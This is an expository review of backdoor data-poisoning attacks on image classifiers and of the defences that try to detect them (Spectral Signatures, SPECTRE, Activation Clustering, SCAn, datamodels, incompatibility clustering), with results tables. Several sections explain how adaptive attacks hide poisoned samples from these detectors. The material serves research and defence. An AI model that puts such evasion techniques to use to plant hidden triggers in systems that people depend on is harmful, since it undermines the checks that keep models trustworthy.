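Tang and colleagues write that SCAn does not depend on poisoned representations being significantly different from clean ones. But J grows with the distance between the two averages, so the method still requires a difference, though a less obvious one. Qi and colleagues later found that TaCT's poison remains notably separate when the network trains with standard data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips and shifts).

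### Poison in a direction of low variance

Spectral Signatures can miss poisoned images even when some direction separates them perfectly from the clean ones. Suppose the representations of clean birds have a standard deviation of 10 in their most variable direction and 1 along the line to the poison. The poison makes up 5% of the class, and its average is 30 units, or 30 standard deviations along that line, from that of the clean birds. But the poison adds only 0.05 × 0.95 × 30², or about 43, to the variance along that line, for a total of about 44. The most variable direction has a variance of 100, so Spectral Signatures would score the images along that direction, where the poisoned images look like the clean ones.

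In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that real poison is commonly hidden this way. In one attack, the clean and poisoned images were indistinguishable in the two directions of highest variance but separate in two low-variance directions.

To fix this, they whiten the representations, rescaling them so that clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance is then 44 along the line to the poison and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it, so the poison is easy to find.

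Whitening needs the covariance of the clean images, which the defender doesn't know. The covariance of the whole class includes the variance that the poison added, so whitening with it gives every direction a variance of 1, including the one that leads to the poison. SCAn uses trusted images to solve this problem. SPECTRE instead estimates the clean covariance from the poisoned class with a method from robust statistics, which assumes that clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution. The method checks where the data are more spread out than a Gaussian allows, removes the most extreme points, and estimates the covariance again, repeating these steps until the data fit.

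The number of images needed for the estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had only 5,000 images per class, far too few for representations of 4,096 numbers. SPECTRE therefore starts by keeping only the k directions in which the representations vary most, with k no more than about 100. If k is too small, this step may discard the direction of the poison, and if k is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable. The defence tries many values of k and keeps the one that gives the images the highest average outlier score after whitening. It uses the same measure to identify the target class, and chose correctly in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time.

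The outlier score has to cope with poison that is spread over several directions, as happens when an attacker uses several triggers. If $\tilde h_i$ is the whitened representation of an image and $\tilde\Sigma$ the covariance of all of them, the score is

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right)$$

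With α = 0, all directions count equally and the score depends only on the length of $\tilde h_i$. As α grows, the most variable direction counts for more, and in the limit it is the only one that matters. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In a test with 500 poisoned images, this setting left none in the training set, while relying on a single direction left 118. In another test, with 62 poisoned images, it left 5, while treating all directions equally left 22.

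Hayase and colleagues compared the defences on CIFAR-10, using poisoned images of trucks labelled "deer" for the pixel and wave attacks. Each defence removed 1.5 times as many images as there were poisoned ones. The k-means method also had an unrealistic advantage, because they specified which cluster contained more poison. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image has one of three trigger pixels, and the test images have all three. The table shows how many poisoned images each defence removed.

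| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success without defence | Spectral Signatures | k-means | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Faint waves | 500 | 98% | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Faint waves | 125 | 91% | 0 | 16 | 123 |
| Distorted images, correct labels | 125 | 84% | 1 | 17 | 125 |

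Spectral Signatures did worse than chance against 125 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger. All the images it removed were clean, whereas removing the same number at random would have caught about five poisoned ones. The attack success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining.

The small share of poison also explains why k-means failed. The algorithm looks for the split that puts the images closest, overall, to the centres of their groups. In a class with 125 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, separating the poison reduces these distances more than cutting the clean images in half only if the poison is over 5 standard deviations from the clean images, using the standard deviation in the direction where the clean images vary most.

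SPECTRE needed the robust estimate to remove most of the poison. In a comparison on the same 125 poisoned images, it removed 124 with the robust estimate, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and none without whitening. Hayase and colleagues did not prove that the complete method works on poisoned networks. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later gave what it describes as the first theoretical justification for the robust covariance step, in a simplified setting.

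SPECTRE was less successful than its abstract suggests. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks with nine other pairs of classes. With three pixels and 125 images, SPECTRE removed at most one poisoned image for three of the pairs. For dogs labelled "cat", the attack succeeded 53% of the time without a defence and 67% of the time after SPECTRE. The researchers suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined. If so, a defender would have had to look for the difference in an earlier layer.

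### When a visible cluster goes undetected

Researchers often demonstrate latent separability with a plot that colours the poisoned images red, but a defender does not know which images are poisoned. Qi and colleagues tested all four defences on an attack that blends a faint second picture into 150 images, 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set. In their plot, the red points form a visible cluster, and the silhouette score for the true division into clean and poisoned images is 0.26.

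Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none of this poison and no clean images, so they must have classified every class as clean. Spectral Signatures removed 54% of the poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 59% of the time after retraining. SPECTRE removed 96% of them and only 0.2% of the clean images, and attack success fell from 89% to 6%. The poison was equally distinct for all four defences, so the results depended on which statistic each defence used.

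A low threshold might not have helped Activation Clustering. In the experiments in *PiDAn* (2022), clean and poisoned classes both had silhouette scores from about 0.08 to 0.14, so no threshold could separate them. In the same paper, Spectral Signatures removed less than half of the poisoned images on ImageNet and less than 30% on GTSRB.

These methods remain in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies the spectral score in federated learning. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) deliberately biases a network towards the backdoor, then uses two clusters in the network's latent representations to separate poisoned from clean images. But the poisoned samples do not always form a separate cluster. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) tried Activation Clustering on speech models that perform several tasks, and found no apparent cluster of poisoned samples in an attack on the recognition of a speaker's age.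 Qi and colleagues deliberately prevented the cluster from forming in image classifiers, with attacks that all four defences failed to stop.

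## The Princeton test of latent separability

By 2021, researchers had shown several times that an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor without leaving a separate cluster of latent representations. An attacker who supplies only data has much less influence over what the network learns. Qi and colleagues, based mainly at Princeton University, tested whether such an attacker can also avoid leaving one, and presented their results at ICLR in 2023.

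### When the attacker trains the network

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained two networks against each other. One of them, the discriminator, learned to tell the latent representations of poisoned images from those of clean ones. The other was the classifier with the backdoor, and its training minimized

$$L_{\text{class}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{disc}}$$

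Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss on the labels, $L_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's loss, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Because of the minus sign, the classifier can lower its total loss by raising the discriminator's loss.

To measure the effect, they ran k-means on the representations and compared the two clusters with the true division into clean and poisoned images. The adjusted Rand index measures this match, from about 0 for a random split to 1 for a perfect one. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the index was 0.998 for an ordinary patch attack and 0.0006 for the new attack. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering reduced the ordinary attack's success rate to 1.5% and 1.9%, but the new attack still succeeded 97.3% and 96.2% of the time against them. Spectral Signatures left 1,050 of the 2,241 poisoned images in the training set, not many fewer than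 the roughly 1,200 that random removal would have left.

In *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (2021), Xia, Niu and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the two groups of representations at three depths in the network. On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed at 99% and clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Three detectors had F1 scores of 90 to 100% against ordinary attacks and 60 to 70% against this one. (F1 combines the share of poisoned images found with the share of flagged images that are poisoned.) In some of these tests half the images were poisoned, so a detector that flagged everything would score 67%.

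The penalty's effect depended on which layers it covered. When Xia and colleagues applied it only to the last hidden layer, Activation Clustering still scored 96% on an earlier layer.

*Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) also trains the trigger itself, which adds a different faint pattern to each image. It reports Rand indices between 0.0002 and 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with attack success above 99%. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong, Qian and Zhang, 2022) similarly forces the two groups of representations together, using a trigger that alters less than 1% of an image's pixels.

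None of these methods works against a defender who trains a new network on the suspect data, because that training doesn't include the extra penalty. In a first attempt at this harder problem, Xia and colleagues designed a trigger that gave poisoned images ordinary-looking representations in a clean network, then trained a new network on the poisoned data. The new network learned an easier way to fit the data, which concealed the poison less. The TaCT attack had reduced separation by changing only the training data, but SPECTRE removed all of TaCT's poison in tests by Qi and colleagues.

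### A trigger that only sometimes means "bird"

In an ordinary dirty-label attack, every image with the trigger has the target label. Qi and colleagues instead put the trigger on images from all classes, gave a random subset of them the target label, and left the true labels on the rest. If the target label is "bird", for example, the training set contains ship images with the trigger under both "bird" and "ship".

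The correctly labelled images should counteract both causes that Qi and colleagues suggest for the cluster, a dominant trigger and a separate shortcut, because a network that relies on either gets these images wrong. To fit all the labels, the network has to combine the trigger with other details of each image, so the trigger should dominate the latent representation less. TaCT's cover images serve a similar purpose. However, TaCT labels every source-class image with the trigger as the target class, so a simple rule still fits its data, whereas no such rule fits random labels.

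Labelling some triggered images correctly weakens the backdoor. If half of the triggered ships are labelled "bird" and half "ship", an ideal learner gives each label a probability of 50%. Qi and colleagues compensate by using a weaker trigger in the training images than at test time. They expect the full-strength trigger to push the network further towards the target class than the weaker one does. As in a clean-label attack, this depends on how real networks generalise, since the full-strength trigger does not occur in the training set.

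The training triggers also vary from image to image, which should scatter the poisoned samples instead of clustering them. The attack tries to remove the separation between poisoned and clean samples in latent representation, but the images themselves still differ from clean photographs because each contains at least part of the trigger.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues built two versions of the attack. Adap-Blend blends a faint second picture into the images, and Adap-Patch uses small patches. They compared these with six earlier attacks, using 150 poisoned samples with the target label in each case, not counting the correctly labelled triggered images.

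Data augmentation can make the clusters clearer or less clear, so Qi and colleagues ran each defence on networks trained with and without it, and reported whichever result was better for the defence. The table shows averages over three runs, and its last column gives the lowest attack success after any of the four defences.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Attack success, no defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Lowest success after a defence |
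|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.47 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Pattern that depends on the image | 0.44 | 97.5% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Distorted images, correct labels | 0.40 | 93.6% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Faint pattern, different for each image | 0.39 | 95.3% | 100% | 0.9% |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 96.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Blended picture | 0.26 | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.11 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 62.0% |
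| Adap-Patch | 0.09 | 97.5% | 0% | 93.1% |

The silhouette score here uses the true division into clean and poisoned samples, which a defender doesn't have. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the other group. The sample's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score of 0.47 means the other group is almost twice as far away as the sample's own group, while a score of 0.1 means it is only about 11% further away. Arbitrary splits of clean classes scored about that low in the Activation Clustering experiments, although those used different networks and representations.

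Activation Clustering and SCAn had already missed the ordinary blended-image attack, so their failure against Adap-Blend is weak evidence that the new attack hides its poison better. SPECTRE's results are more informative. It removed at least 96% of the poison in each of the six earlier attacks, but after it filtered the data from the new ones, Adap-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adap-Patch 94.8%.

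These two attacks refute the claim that a successful backdoor always produces a cluster that such defences can find. They don't show that clusters are rare. All six earlier attacks produced one, even though they had quite different triggers.

### What concealment costs

Qi and colleagues tested Adap-Patch's varied patches without its correctly labelled images. The attack succeeded 100.0% of the time, but SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison. Adding the correctly labelled images reduced attack success only to 98.8%, and SPECTRE then removed none of the poison. The correctly labelled images were therefore essential to hiding this attack.

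The loss was greater for Adap-Blend. In the next experiment, Qi and colleagues kept the 150 poisoned samples and varied only the number of correctly labeled images containing the trigger.

| Correctly labelled triggered images | Attack success, no defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
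| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

With 200 correctly labelled images, SPECTRE already found no poison, so adding more of these images only weakened the backdoor. Differences of a few points in the last column may be due to chance, because in two of these rows the attack did better after the defence than before it, although SPECTRE had removed no poison.

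In the last row, three quarters of the triggered training images have their true labels. An ideal learner would give the target class a probability of about 25% for images like these, but the full-strength trigger still worked more than half the time. When Qi and colleagues ran Adap-Blend with the same trigger in training and testing, attack success was only 52.1%, and SPECTRE removed 28.0% of the poison. The weaker and more varied training triggers therefore made the attack both more successful and harder to detect.

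The method also worked with a trigger made of a few separate pixels, which other researchers had designed for federated learning. SPECTRE removed 64.0% of the poisoned images from the original attack, but 10.0% after Qi and colleagues added correctly labelled images. With the added images, the attack's success rate before any defence fell from 87.7% to 73.8%.

Both attacks need a moderate number of poisoned samples. With 50, Adap-Patch succeeded 75.1% of the time and Adap-Blend only 18.1%. With 1,000, the defences worked much better than with 150. Qi and colleagues explain that when so many images contain the trigger, the network learns a strong signal for it despite the correct labels.

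Using little poison isn't enough by itself, however. When they cut the ordinary blended-picture attack to 50 samples, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them.

### The difference that remains

Qi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on representations of target-class samples labeled as poisoned or clean, to find the flat boundary that best separated the two groups. The groups were much closer together than in the ordinary attacks, but they still differed.

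This test exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Qi and colleagues plotted the same samples they used to fit the boundary. Each representation has 64 numbers, and there are only 150 poisoned samples. Even if both groups came from the same distribution, their averages could differ by chance by roughly √(64/150), or 0.65 standard deviations, along the best direction.

The results for Spectral Signatures are better evidence of a real difference, because that defence ran without labels showing which images were poisoned. It discarded 225 images from each class. A random choice would have caught about 4.4% of the poisoned images, but Spectral Signatures caught 13.3% in Adap-Blend and 10.0% in Adap-Patch. The poisoned images still differed statistically from the clean ones, but far too little for the defence to stop either attack.

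SPECTRE may have failed for a different reason. It removes images only from the class that looks most suspicious. Picking 225 images at random from the target class would have caught six or seven of the 150 poisoned samples on average. Against Adap-Patch, SPECTRE caught none in three runs, which suggests that it was removing images from the wrong class.

A test on a VGG-16 network supports the same conclusion. Spectral Signatures, a simpler method that checks every class, removed 59.3% of the Adap-Blend poison and 53.3% of the Adap-Patch poison, while SPECTRE again removed none. Many of the poisoned samples were therefore distinct enough to detect, and the attack may have succeeded against SPECTRE mainly by hiding which class was the target.

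The adaptive attacks hid their poison more convincingly on Imagenette. SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks there and none from the adaptive ones. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, it also removed none from the adaptive attacks, but it missed three of the four ordinary attacks too. Spectral Signatures removed 74.4% of the Adap-Patch poison on GTSRB, along with a quarter of the clean images.

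Using the full-strength trigger at test time can also expose the attack. The overlay test STRIP found only 21.3% of the Adap-Patch poison in the training set, but at test time it caught 99.9% of the triggered images while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. An attacker can avoid this by weakening the test trigger, but the attack then succeeds less often. With the faintest trigger that Qi and colleagues tried, STRIP caught 5.3% of triggered images, but the attack succeeded only 25.6% of the time. For Adap-Blend, however, STRIP flagged triggered test images less often than clean ones.

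Hiding the cluster also did not protect Adap-Patch from Neural Cleanse's pattern search. After this defence, the attack succeeded only 2.2% of the time.

### The same attacks in other networks

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used a small ResNet-20 with about 270,000 parameters. Largely the same group later tried both attacks on a ResNet18 with 11.2 million parameters, in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). They report much stronger latent separation for Adap-Blend in the larger network. SPECTRE now found 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poison and 77.8% of the Adap-Patch poison. After retraining, attack success fell from 84.8% to 3.9% for Adap-Blend and from 100% to 1.1% for Adap-Patch.

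The backdoor worked at least as well in the larger network as in the small one, so a failure to learn it does not explain the difference. Whether the poison forms a cluster depends on the network as well as the data. The defender chooses the network and can clean the data with one, then train a different one for use, so the attacker would have to hide the poison in every network the defender might try.

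The defender has no simple rule for choosing, though. A larger latent representation is not enough. SPECTRE removed no adaptive poison in VGG-16 or MobileNet-V2, whose representations have 512 and 1,280 numbers, compared with 64 in the small ResNet. Even in the ResNet18, Activation Clustering and SCAn found no adaptive poison on CIFAR-10, and SPECTRE found none on GTSRB.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), which also used a ResNet18, Spectral Signatures reduced the success rate of Adap-Blend from about 67% to 7%, and Activation Clustering reduced it to 10%, but SCAn left it at about 70%. The Activation Clustering result directly contradicts the Princeton experiments. The defences' settings may explain the disagreement, because SCAn also failed to stop the ordinary blended picture in the 2023 tests, whereas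 it found 93% of that poison in the Princeton group's ResNet18.

*A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, a 2024 study, supports the original finding. In its test of a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, the ordinary blended poison was visibly separate from the clean samples, while the Adap-Blend poison was mixed in with them. None of the four defences removed much of the Adap-Blend poison.

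According to *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025), recent strong attacks can "easily" break the separation between clean and poisoned representations. That overstates what the Princeton attacks can do, because their results vary so much with the network, the dataset and the amount of poison.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) gives a more cautious assessment, comparing the traces that attacks leave in images, latent representations and network parameters. Adaptive attacks had low separability in the representations, but their success was less stable than that of other attacks and their other traces remained visible. The low separability also depended on how fragmented a class is and how well the attack works. A network that has barely learned a backdoor is unlikely to represent the poison separately, so a missing cluster is evidence of concealment only if the attack succeeds.

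## Triggers that are ordinary features of images

Qi and colleagues made poisoned images hard to find in the latent representations, but each one still contained at least part of an artificial trigger. A trigger can also be something that appears in ordinary photographs. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack cannot tell such a trigger from any other feature of the images.

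### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE treat poisoned images as outliers, an approach from robust statistics. Statisticians in that field usually assume that the genuine data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve, which lets them prove that a method works. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so there is no general standard for what counts as an outlier.

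In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these images was more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when they added a hat to it. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph and "cat" is the right label, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag it.

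Other triggers require no change to the training set. Pasting a small tennis ball onto a photograph of a fish made an ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes a network more likely to classify them as deer. Khaddaj and colleagues give no success rates for these triggers.

Natural triggers are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models from the internet, all trained normally on clean data, and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 94% of 50,000 test images to be classified as a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of test reviews.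 The researchers attribute these triggers mainly to the composition of the training data. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them.

### Distinct from what?

Suppose 5% of the cats in a training set wear hats. An attacker may have added the hats, or the pictures may come from people who dress up their cats. If the training set is the same in both cases, a detector that receives nothing else must give the same answer. In the mixture formula, the defender observes only the training distribution, which many different pairs of clean and poisoned distributions could produce.

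This argument does not show that poison can work without differing in distribution from clean data. If 0.1% of genuine cat photographs include a hat and all the poisoned ones do, the total variation distance between the two groups is at least 0.999, even though each poisoned image is plausible on its own. The attack also depends on hats being rare in images of other classes. If the training set had 100 cats in hats and 900 correctly labelled dogs and horses in hats, a hat would be weak evidence for the label "cat".

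The defender doesn't know how common hats are on genuine cats. A thousand trusted photographs of cats would help, if the defender thought to check for hats. About one of them would include a hat, compared with about 50 of every thousand in the training set. The defender still couldn't tell the attacker's hats from genuine ones, but could remove every cat in a hat and lose few genuine images.

The training sets in the tennis ball and antlers examples contain no poisoned images to compare with clean ones. These triggers are not backdoors under the definition in Tang and colleagues' study of task similarity, because a clean model already responds to them. The examples show that a model can respond to a trigger without having been attacked, so a detector that examines only the finished model may flag a clean one.

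*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also makes an assumption so that detection is a meaningful problem. An attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on one trigger input but agrees with the original almost everywhere else. An attacker who chose the trigger could too easily make the backdoor undetectable, so the trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. Because the trigger has exactly the same distribution as those inputs, the defender can only succeed by examining the function. The attacker writes the function directly, so the result doesn't establish whether a network could learn such a backdoor from poisoned data.

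### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence needs an assumption, and they describe how the existing assumptions can fail. Some defences assume latent separability, which adaptive attacks can violate. Others assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Still others guarantee that no attack below a certain size can change a prediction, which works well only if features shared by many images are enough for good accuracy. Many useful features are rare, so these guarantees cover few images. According to *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, the best such method at the time covered only 16% of CIFAR-10 against 50 poisoned images.

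Khaddaj and colleagues instead propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature φ is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as having cat ears or having the patch. Its support Φ(S) is the set of images in the training set S that have it. Its strength is how much adding one more training image with the feature changes the model's predictions for other images that have it.

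To measure this effect, they train many networks on random subsets S′ of the training set. For an example z, the margin f(z; S′) is the network's score for z's label minus its highest score for any other label. (For a patched ship labelled "bird", the label here is "bird".) The average margin on images with the feature, when k of the training images have it, is

$$g_\phi(k)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S')\;\big|\;|\Phi(S')|=k,\ z\notin S'\big]\Big]$$

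and the strength of the feature is

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

For example, if the average margin on patched images is 4.00 when the training subset contains 375 patched images and 4.02 when it contains 376, the strength at 375 is 0.02.

The formal assumption compares the trigger only with features that appear in the same number of images. If p images have the trigger and each subset contains a fraction α of the training set, a typical subset has k = αp triggered images, and the trigger must be stronger than all those features at that value of k.

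Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this assumption is tied to the attack's success. The margin on triggered images is low without poison, because a clean model gives them their true labels, and high with all the poison, so it must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. But the steep rise need not be at αp, where the assumption requires it, and the average rise per poisoned image falls as the amount of poison grows. If the margin rises by 15 in total, the average strength is 0.06 with 250 poisoned images and 0.006 with 2,500.

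The attack's success also doesn't rule out a stronger natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to find the attacker's feature first. But the defender has a reason to do so, because the attacker has already chosen that feature and knows how to use it. Removing a strong natural feature could also make the classifier less accurate. One of Khaddaj and colleagues' examples of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, which the classifier recognises much more accurately with each additional photograph.

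### Images that support one another

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, and there are far too many possible groups of images to test each one by training networks. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this with datamodels, which some of them had helped to introduce in 2022. A datamodel predicts the margin on an example z by adding up one weight for each image in the training subset:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z;S')]\approx\sum_{i\in S'}w_{z,i}$$

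A positive weight means that training on image i tends to raise the margin on z. The weights come from a linear regression on the results of many networks, each trained on a different random subset. The defender can use the same networks for every z, and so gets a weight for every pair of training images.

The strength of any feature then follows from the table. If p of the n training images have the feature, its strength is approximately

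$$s_\phi\approx\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in\Phi}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in\Phi}w_{z,i}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi}w_{z,i}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the average weight of images with the feature minus the average weight of images without it. The subtraction is necessary because all the subsets have the same size, so adding an image with the feature means removing one without it.

Finding the strongest feature now means finding the group of p images that most raise one another's margins. Suppose there are 750 patched images, each pair of them has a weight of 0.02, and all other weights are 0. This group has a strength of 0.02. If the defender replaces half of the group with clean images, only a quarter of the pairs contain two patched images, and the strength falls to about 0.005.

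Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group is exactly the set of poisoned images if the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough amount and the datamodels are accurate enough. They would have to be extremely accurate. The error bound grows with the fourth root of the number of training images, a factor of about 15 for CIFAR-10, and in most of the paper's experiments one more poisoned image raised the margin by no more than about 0.05. Even on a generous reading, the datamodels' typical error would have to be well under 0.01, although the margins vary by 10 or more. The proof explains the idea behind the method, but it probably doesn't apply to the experiments.

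Finding the best group exactly is also too slow. A commercial solver took several days on a simplified version of the problem, and the defender doesn't know p anyway. The practical method starts from a random group and repeatedly swaps one member for one non-member, choosing the swap that most improves the total, until no swap improves it. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. Images that often end up in the final groups get a high score, with smaller groups counting for more. The defender then discards the 10% of images with the highest scores.

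### Data that do not help each other

Jin, Sun and Rinard, in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, had already proposed another defence that looks at the effects of training instead of latent representations. They start from the idea that practising on clean images doesn't help a network with poisoned ones, or the reverse. For two sets of examples S and T, let

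$$\epsilon(S\mid T;\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim S\cup T}\big[\text{error on }S\text{ after training on }S'\big]$$

where S′ is a random fraction α of the two sets combined. When T is empty, this is the error of S on itself, written ε(S; α). The set T is incompatible with S if

$$\epsilon(S\mid T;\alpha)\ge\epsilon(S;\alpha)$$

so that adding T does not reduce the error on S.

Their main theorem assumes that every subset of the clean data is incompatible with every subset of the poisoned data, and vice versa. Under this assumption, if a group has the lowest possible error on itself and no smaller group matches that error, it is either entirely clean or entirely poisoned. To see why, suppose a mixed group of 60 clean and 40 poisoned images had the lowest error, 5%. Separating the two parts would not raise the error on either, so at least one part would have an error of 5% or less on its own.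 The mixed group would therefore not be the smallest group with the lowest error.

In practice, the defence repeatedly trains a network on a sample of the data and keeps the examples with the lowest loss, until it finds a group that the network can easily learn by training on only part of it. It then sets that group aside and looks for another. The theorem doesn't identify which groups are poisoned, so Jin, Sun and Rinard train a network on each group and have it vote on the others. Clean images are the majority, so the clean groups should outvote the poisoned ones.

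They tested the defence in 165 scenarios on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with poison making up 5%, 10% or 20% of a class in most cases. It reduced attack success below 1% in 134 of them. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on GTSRB. Against the standard dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, the defence succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios, compared with 5 for the next-best defence. It did worse with more poison, succeeding in 50 of 55 scenarios at the lowest level and 36 of 55 at the highest.

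The assumption looks doubtful for clean-label attacks. A photograph of a bird with a patch and the label "bird" can still help a network recognise birds, so it may be compatible with the clean data. The vote has the same weakness, because a network trained on clean images would usually agree with the label. The defence still worked in 41 of 45 clean-label scenarios. These used images from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry), which distorted them to make them hard to classify. Jin and colleagues found that adding these images to the training data lowered overall accuracy on clean images, although accuracy on the images' own class rose.

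### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues compared their method with this defence and with three others that look for clusters in latent representations. They tested against eight attacks, four with false labels and four with correct ones. For each attack they trained 100,000 small networks, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors.

The table shows attack success after each defence. Judging by the plots, the poisoning rates for the clean-label attacks are shares of the target class, which is why these attacks use so few images.

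| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, trigger A | 750 | 87.9% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| False labels, trigger A | 2,500 | 96.4% | 95.4% | not given | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| False labels, trigger B | 750 | 50.5% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| False labels, trigger B | 2,500 | 99.2% | 95.9% | not given | 0.8% | 2.3% |
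| Correct labels, distorted | 75 | 15.7% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Correct labels, distorted | 250 | 58.6% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Correct labels, not distorted | 250 | 26.1% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Correct labels, not distorted | 500 | 50.6% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The strongest-feature method reduced every attack's success rate to below 4%. The Activation Clustering defence changed the success rates of the dirty-label attacks by less than one percentage point. SPECTRE also failed against these attacks, although it had removed nearly all the poison in many of its designers' own tests.

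Incompatibility clustering did slightly better than the new method on the first six attacks and clearly worse on the last two. Khaddaj and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues' attack as one that can violate the incompatibility assumption. In their results, however, the defence stopped that attack when the images were distorted and had trouble when they were not. This fits the explanation that an easily recognisable, correctly labelled bird is compatible with other birds. The undistorted attacks are also weak, succeeding at most about half the time without any defence.

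The new method lowered accuracy on clean images by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for incompatibility clustering, although Khaddaj and colleagues write that there was no substantial drop. One reason for the larger drop may be that the method discards at least 5,000 images whatever the attack. When only 75 images are poisoned, at least 4,925 of the discarded images are clean.

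None of the eight attacks uses a hat or another natural object as its trigger. The experiments show that the method finds artificial triggers without relying on latent separability, but they don't test it on natural triggers, which motivated the method.

### The failure at 5% poison

To check their assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues used the datamodels to estimate how strongly the trigger affects each training image. They then calculated the AUROC, which is how often a random poisoned image has a higher estimate than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC was at least 97% in seven of the eight settings, but only 60.9% for trigger A with 2,500 poisoned images.

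The cause was the number of poisoned images. Each network had trained on half the training set, which included about 1,250 poisoned images, more than enough to learn the backdoor. A few more or fewer therefore made no difference, and the estimated strength was essentially zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained each network on 30% of the training set instead, the AUROC rose to 99.3%.

The poisoned images and their distance from the clean distribution were the same in both cases. Only the size of the training subsets had changed. A group of images can therefore be completely distinct in distribution without standing out by its marginal effect on training. The defender has to choose a subset size at which the network is still learning the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues discovered their bad choice with a measure that uses the true list of poisoned images, which a real defender doesn't have.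 A defender could try several sizes, but each one would require training another 100,000 networks.

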